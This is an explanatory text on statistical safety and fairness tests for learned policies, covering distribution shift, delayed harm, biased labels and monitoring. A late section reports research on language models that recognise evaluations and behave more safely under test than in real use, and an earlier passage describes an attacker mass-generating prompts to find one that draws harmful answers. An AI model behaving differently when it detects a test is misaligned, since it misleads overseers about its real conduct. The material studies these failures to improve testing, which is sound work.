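The navigation policy in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* had an average cost of 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth of episodes, which implies a standard deviation of at least 40. With a standard deviation of 40 and a limit of 25, an observed average of 19 would pass the t bound after about 120 new episodes. If an episode could cost as much as 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 42,000 episodes, which a simulator can also produce.

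Testing a new policy for the same robot on records from an old policy would be far harder. Even if the two policies were so similar that the mean squared importance weight was 1.01 per step, that figure would compound to about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. Ten thousand recorded episodes would then provide about as much information as half an episode run under the new policy. A search might find an excellent policy, but no realistic amount of old data would be enough to certify it.

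In blackjack, the only problem was too little evidence, and more episodes solved it. On the drug-use data, GC-PG's better search raised the reward, but the dataset had too few people for any search to have found a high-reward policy that would pass the held-out constraint check.

The held-out estimate helps the lender tell why a candidate failed the test. If the candidate wrongly refuses 12% of 800 held-out applicants, it probably exceeds the 10% limit, and the lender should improve the search. A candidate that wrongly refuses 9% also fails the test but may well be within the limit, so the lender could collect more test data or look for a policy with a lower rate of wrongful refusals.

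## When a passed test does not hold in use

Every test described so far relies on the held-out cases having the same distribution as the cases the policy will handle in use. But held-out records come from the past, and the distribution can change, so a policy can pass a sound test and later exceed its limit.

Suppose the lender's policy wrongly refuses 4% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B. When the lender collected its records, group B made up 10% of applicants, so the overall rate was 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%, within the 10% limit. The lender then opens branches in another region, and group B's share rises to 40%. The overall rate is now 10.4%, although the policy and its error rate in each group have not changed. The overall rate exceeds the limit whenever group B's share is above 37.5%.

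### Changes in who applies

Researchers call it demographic shift when the groups' shares change but the people within each group still resemble those in the records. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) distinguishes it from label shift, in which the outcomes become more or less common. Label shift can increase the share of applicants the lender wrongly refuses when more applicants become creditworthy. If the policy refuses 12% of creditworthy applicants, and 70% of all applicants are creditworthy, it wrongly refuses 8.4% of all applicants. If an economic upturn makes 90% of applicants creditworthy and the policy still refuses 12% of creditworthy applicants, wrongful refusals rise to 10.8% of all applicants.

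*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) adapted the safety test to changes in group shares. The user supplies either the exact shares expected in use or a range for each. The paper's algorithm, Shifty, uses the held-out data to compute an upper bound on unfairness in the population where the user will apply the model. If the user gives ranges, the bound has to hold for the worst shares within them. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) notes that the test works with any method of training the model.

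The lender can do a similar calculation with importance weights. Suppose it holds out 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the policy wrongly refuses 36 from group A and 20 from group B. If group B will make up 40% of applicants, each record from group A counts 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 times and each record from group B counts 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 times. The weighted total is 104 wrongful refusals in 1,000, or 10.4%. The table gives the 95% t bound for several values of group B's share.

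| Group B's share in use | Estimated wrongful refusals | Margin | Upper bound | Result for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 1.2 points | 6.8% | Pass |
| 20% | 7.2% | 1.7 points | 8.9% | Pass |
| 30% | 8.8% | 2.3 points | 11.1% | Fail |
| 40% | 10.4% | 3.0 points | 13.4% | Fail |

A lender who expects a share between 10% and 30% has to use the third row, where the policy fails even though its estimated rate is only 8.8%. With the same mix of records, the lender would need about 3,650 held-out applicants for the policy to pass. The margin widens because the estimate depends more and more on 100 people from group B, so extra records from that group would help most.

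In *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, Giguere (2021) reports experiments on student records in which the constraints limited unfairness between male and female students, and the racial mix of the students changed after training. Such a change can affect fairness between the sexes. For example, if a classifier favours men by 10 points in one racial group and women by 10 points in another, the gaps cancel when the groups are the same size but leave a gap of 6 points when the mix is 80/20.

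Giguere tested all five fairness definitions from the earlier experiments. After the shift, the ordinary Seldonian algorithms exceeded the permitted failure rate, while the adapted ones stayed within it, even when he chose the shift to do as much damage as possible. The adapted algorithms were generally less accurate and needed more data before they returned a model. For demographic parity, however, the version with the t bound needed only about as much data as the standard algorithms.

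Shifty can only accept or reject a model that learned from the original population. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) instead adjusts the training data to resemble the new population and trains a new model. In its experiments, this produced fairer models than Shifty at similar or higher accuracy, even though Shifty received the exact test distribution. The experiments compared average unfairness, whereas Shifty is meant to limit the chance of returning an unfair model. A user could combine the two by retraining for the new population and then applying the adapted test.

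Neither repair helps if the people within a group change, for instance because a factory closes in a town where many of group B's applicants live. Giguere's dissertation also covers more general shifts, but protecting against them again lowers accuracy and requires more data. Suppose the lender wants the guarantee to hold under any change in which no type of case becomes more than 1.5 times as common. In the worst case, wrongful refusals become 1.5 times as common, so the lender has to show that their current rate is below 6.7% to guarantee that it stays below 10%. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) similarly bounds how unfair a predictor can become on populations within a given distance of the original. The user still has to supply that distance, and nobody can tell from the held-out records alone how much the future will differ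 from them.

### Harm that appears years later

A decision can also satisfy a fairness constraint when it is made and later harm the group the constraint was meant to protect. In the fairness example, the equal-grant policy satisfied demographic parity by lending to 95 of group B's 100 creditworthy applicants and 45 of its 100 would-be defaulters. Suppose that two years later, each borrower who repaid has £500 more in savings than they would have had without the loan, and each defaulter has £1,500 less. The group would then be worse off by an average of £100 per applicant. The equal-error policy violated demographic parity, but it lent to 90 creditworthy applicants and only 10 would-be defaulters, so it would leave the group better off by an average of £150 per applicant.

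In 2018, Lydia Liu and colleagues showed that common fairness criteria can have this effect, but they assumed a known formula linking decisions to later well-being. The algorithm in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, called ELF, needs only records of how people fared after earlier decisions. For the lender, the constraint could be

g(θ) = τ − E[I | the applicant belongs to group B],

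where I is an applicant's savings rate two years after a decision by the new policy, and τ is the average under the old one. The constraint holds if the group's later savings do not fall. ELF estimates I by importance sampling and tests the candidate on held-out records. A second constraint can protect group A.

The researchers tested ELF on data about young people leaving foster care in the United States, using a classifier that predicted whether each person would have a full-time job. The data did not record how the predictions affected people's lives, so the researchers simulated a delayed effect, equal to α times the prediction plus (1 − α) times random noise. The new classifier had to leave both Black and White youths at least as well off as the old one did, with δ = 0.1 for each group.

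With α = 0.9 and 500 trials for each amount of data, ELF never returned a classifier that broke either constraint. Methods that enforce ordinary fairness definitions always broke the constraint for Black youths. With 1,000 records, ELF's classifiers were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the other methods, but the gap shrank with more data. ELF returned a classifier in 91% of trials with 4,096 records. It returned one less often when α was close to 0, because the small effect of the predictions was hard to distinguish from noise.

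This experiment is an easy case because the invented effect increases with every positive prediction, so the constraint only requires the new classifier to predict a job at least as often as the old one in each group. The other methods lacked this constraint, so their failures are unsurprising. Real effects depend on who receives a positive decision, as the savings example shows, and are harder to estimate.

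A long delay also makes the assumption of an unchanged population less plausible. To measure savings after two years, the lender has to use data on people who applied at least two years ago, when interest rates and wages may have been different. The ELF paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not hold if the world has changed between when the data was collected and when the classifier is used.

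### People who adapt and people who attack

The policy itself can cause the data to change. Chen and colleagues list users' adaptation to a deployed predictor among the sources of distribution shift. If a lender refuses everyone with debts above £20,000, some applicants will move part of their debt into a relative's name. Low recorded debt then predicts repayment less well than it did in the held-out data.

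Applicants may also stop applying. Suppose the policy wrongly refuses 100 of every 1,000 applicants, and half of those 100 hear about the refusals and stay away. The lender now wrongly refuses 50 of 950 applicants. Its measured rate of wrongful refusals has fallen from 10% to 5.3%, although it has approved no one new.

An attacker looks for cases that the test missed. Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 ordinary prompts. It will usually pass a test of 3,000 prompts with a limit of 0.1%. An attacker who generates 30,000 similar prompts by computer has a 95% chance of finding at least one that gets a harmful answer, and can then post it online. If 1% of all prompts then use it and it works half the time, the rate of harmful answers is 0.5%, five times the limit.

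The developer can add known attacks to the held-out prompts, but the resulting bound covers only attacks like those. In Giguere's adversarial experiments, the opponent could change the population only within set limits. An attacker on the internet has no such limits, so a safety test based on random sampling provides little evidence of how the policy will behave with the most determined users.

### Language models that recognise a test

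Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated. It undermines a safety test if the model behaves differently when it detects one. The held-out prompts then differ from most users' prompts because the model can recognise them as tests, even if both cover the same topics.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of the prompts it classifies as tests and 3% of those it classifies as real use. It classifies 90% of test prompts and 10% of real prompts as tests. It then gives harmful answers to about 0.4% of prompts in the test and 2.7% in use. With 3,000 held-out prompts, a typical upper bound on the test rate would be about 0.65%, so the model would pass a test with a 1% limit.

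In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use by showing each model 746 transcripts and asking whether each transcript came from an evaluation. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

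These figures measure what models can do when asked, so they don't show how often models consider the question unprompted. Some do so openly. The forum review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

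A low count of responses that mention being tested is little reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it recognised a test, and the activations barely predicted which responses would contain one. The test prompts came from a benchmark and the real ones from chat logs, so the activations may partly reflect differences in style.

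The evidence that models act on this recognition is mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed some of Sonnet 4.5's internal features, including one linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising tests had improved its results, though suppressing suspicion might also have made the model less careful in general.

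Knecht and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in eight open models. They inserted statements about being tested into the models' reasoning, or removed them, and compared the answers. Statements inserted a third of the way through had almost no effect. Inserting them at the start moved answers to political questions towards neutrality by 11.3 percentage points, which suggests that the models usually settle on an answer early. The models rarely gave unsafe answers with or without the statements, so recognising a test could not have made them much safer. The researchers also could not remove a model's recognition of a test if the model did not express it.

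*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which changing models' awareness of tests made some safer and others less safe. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly in a simulation because it recognises that nothing real is at stake. Test awareness can therefore shift results in either direction, so a developer cannot correct for it by a standard amount.

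One remedy is for the developer to take real conversations, remove the old model's last reply, and have the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced nine messages, and that these traces affected whether judges thought a transcript came from real use. Another remedy is to suppress the model's internal recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which this made a specially trained model behave in tests as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack.

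### Errors in the constraint itself

A policy that passed its test can also be unfair or unsafe in use when conditions stay the same, because g may measure the wrong thing. Learned cost models make errors, and human records can contain biased labels. Suppose 100 people in group B repaid their trial loans, but debt collectors recorded 30 of them as defaulters for late payments that they overlook in group A. A policy trained on these records refuses those 30 and five others. According to the records, it wrongly refuses five of 70 creditworthy people, or 7%, but it actually wrongly refuses 35 of 100. Held-out records contain the same bias, so the test also gives a figure of about 7%.

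Missing data about group membership can hide a gap too. Suppose the lender does not record ethnicity and guesses it from names and addresses, with 80% accuracy in each of two equally large groups. The policy grants loans to 80% of one group and 50% of the other. If the wrong guesses have nothing to do with the lending decisions, the apparent rates are 74% and 56%. The measured gap is 18 points instead of 30, so with enough data the policy passes a test with a 20-point limit. A lender that knows how accurate its guesses are can correct the gap by dividing it by 0.6, but this also makes the margin of error two thirds wider.

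The most basic error is to leave a harm out of the constraints. The search then does nothing to avoid policies that cause the harm, and may favour them if they score higher. For example, the most profitable loans might go to people who repay by borrowing from someone else at a higher rate. The lender would record these loans as successes, and the policy would satisfy every constraint on refusals and defaults.

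### What monitoring can catch

Developers can keep monitoring a policy after it passes the safety test, and retest it. This works well when group shares change. If the lender records group membership, it can see group B's share rising before any loan falls due, and recompute the upper bound with new weights.

Changes within groups take longer to detect because the lender has to wait to see whether loans are repaid. To measure wrongful refusals, it also has to keep lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its policy would refuse. Suppose it gets 10,000 applications a year, its policy refuses 3,000 of them, and it lends to a random 150 of those 3,000. If 60 repay, about 40% of refusals are wrongful, which is 12% of all applicants. The 95% lower bound is about 10.0%, just enough to show that the policy exceeds the limit. If a repaid loan earns £100 and a default costs £200, this check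 costs £12,000 a year.

Monitoring cannot detect delayed harm until it appears, so it can protect later applicants but not the earliest ones. Similarly, a developer can search its logs for a new attack, block it and test the revised model, but some users will already have received harmful answers. New tests can be quick to prepare. Anthropic reports that it created four sets of behavioural tests in a few days with a program called Bloom. However, each set contains 100 test conversations, and finding no harm in 100 conversations shows only that the rate of harm is below about 3%.

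Monitoring real use can also expose evaluation awareness. If people review a random sample of users' conversations and find harmful answers at a rate of 2.7%, compared with 0.4% in the test, the developer knows that the test was misleading, even without knowing why. The comparison requires access to private conversations and a judge of harm that is reliable in both settings.

Monitoring must also account for repeated testing. If the lender runs a 5% test on new data every week, a policy that stays exactly at its limit has a 93% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. The betting methods described earlier allow continuous checks without this problem.

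Collecting more of the same records does not reveal errors in the constraint. To find biased labels, the lender has to check a sample of them against bank statements or ask a second team to relabel the cases. A voluntary survey can supply missing group data, though the people who answer may differ from those who do not. The lender has to rely on complaints, appeals and interviews with borrowers to find harms that nobody specified. If these show that borrowers are taking out other loans to make their payments, the lender can start recording that outcome, add a constraint on it and rerun the procedure.
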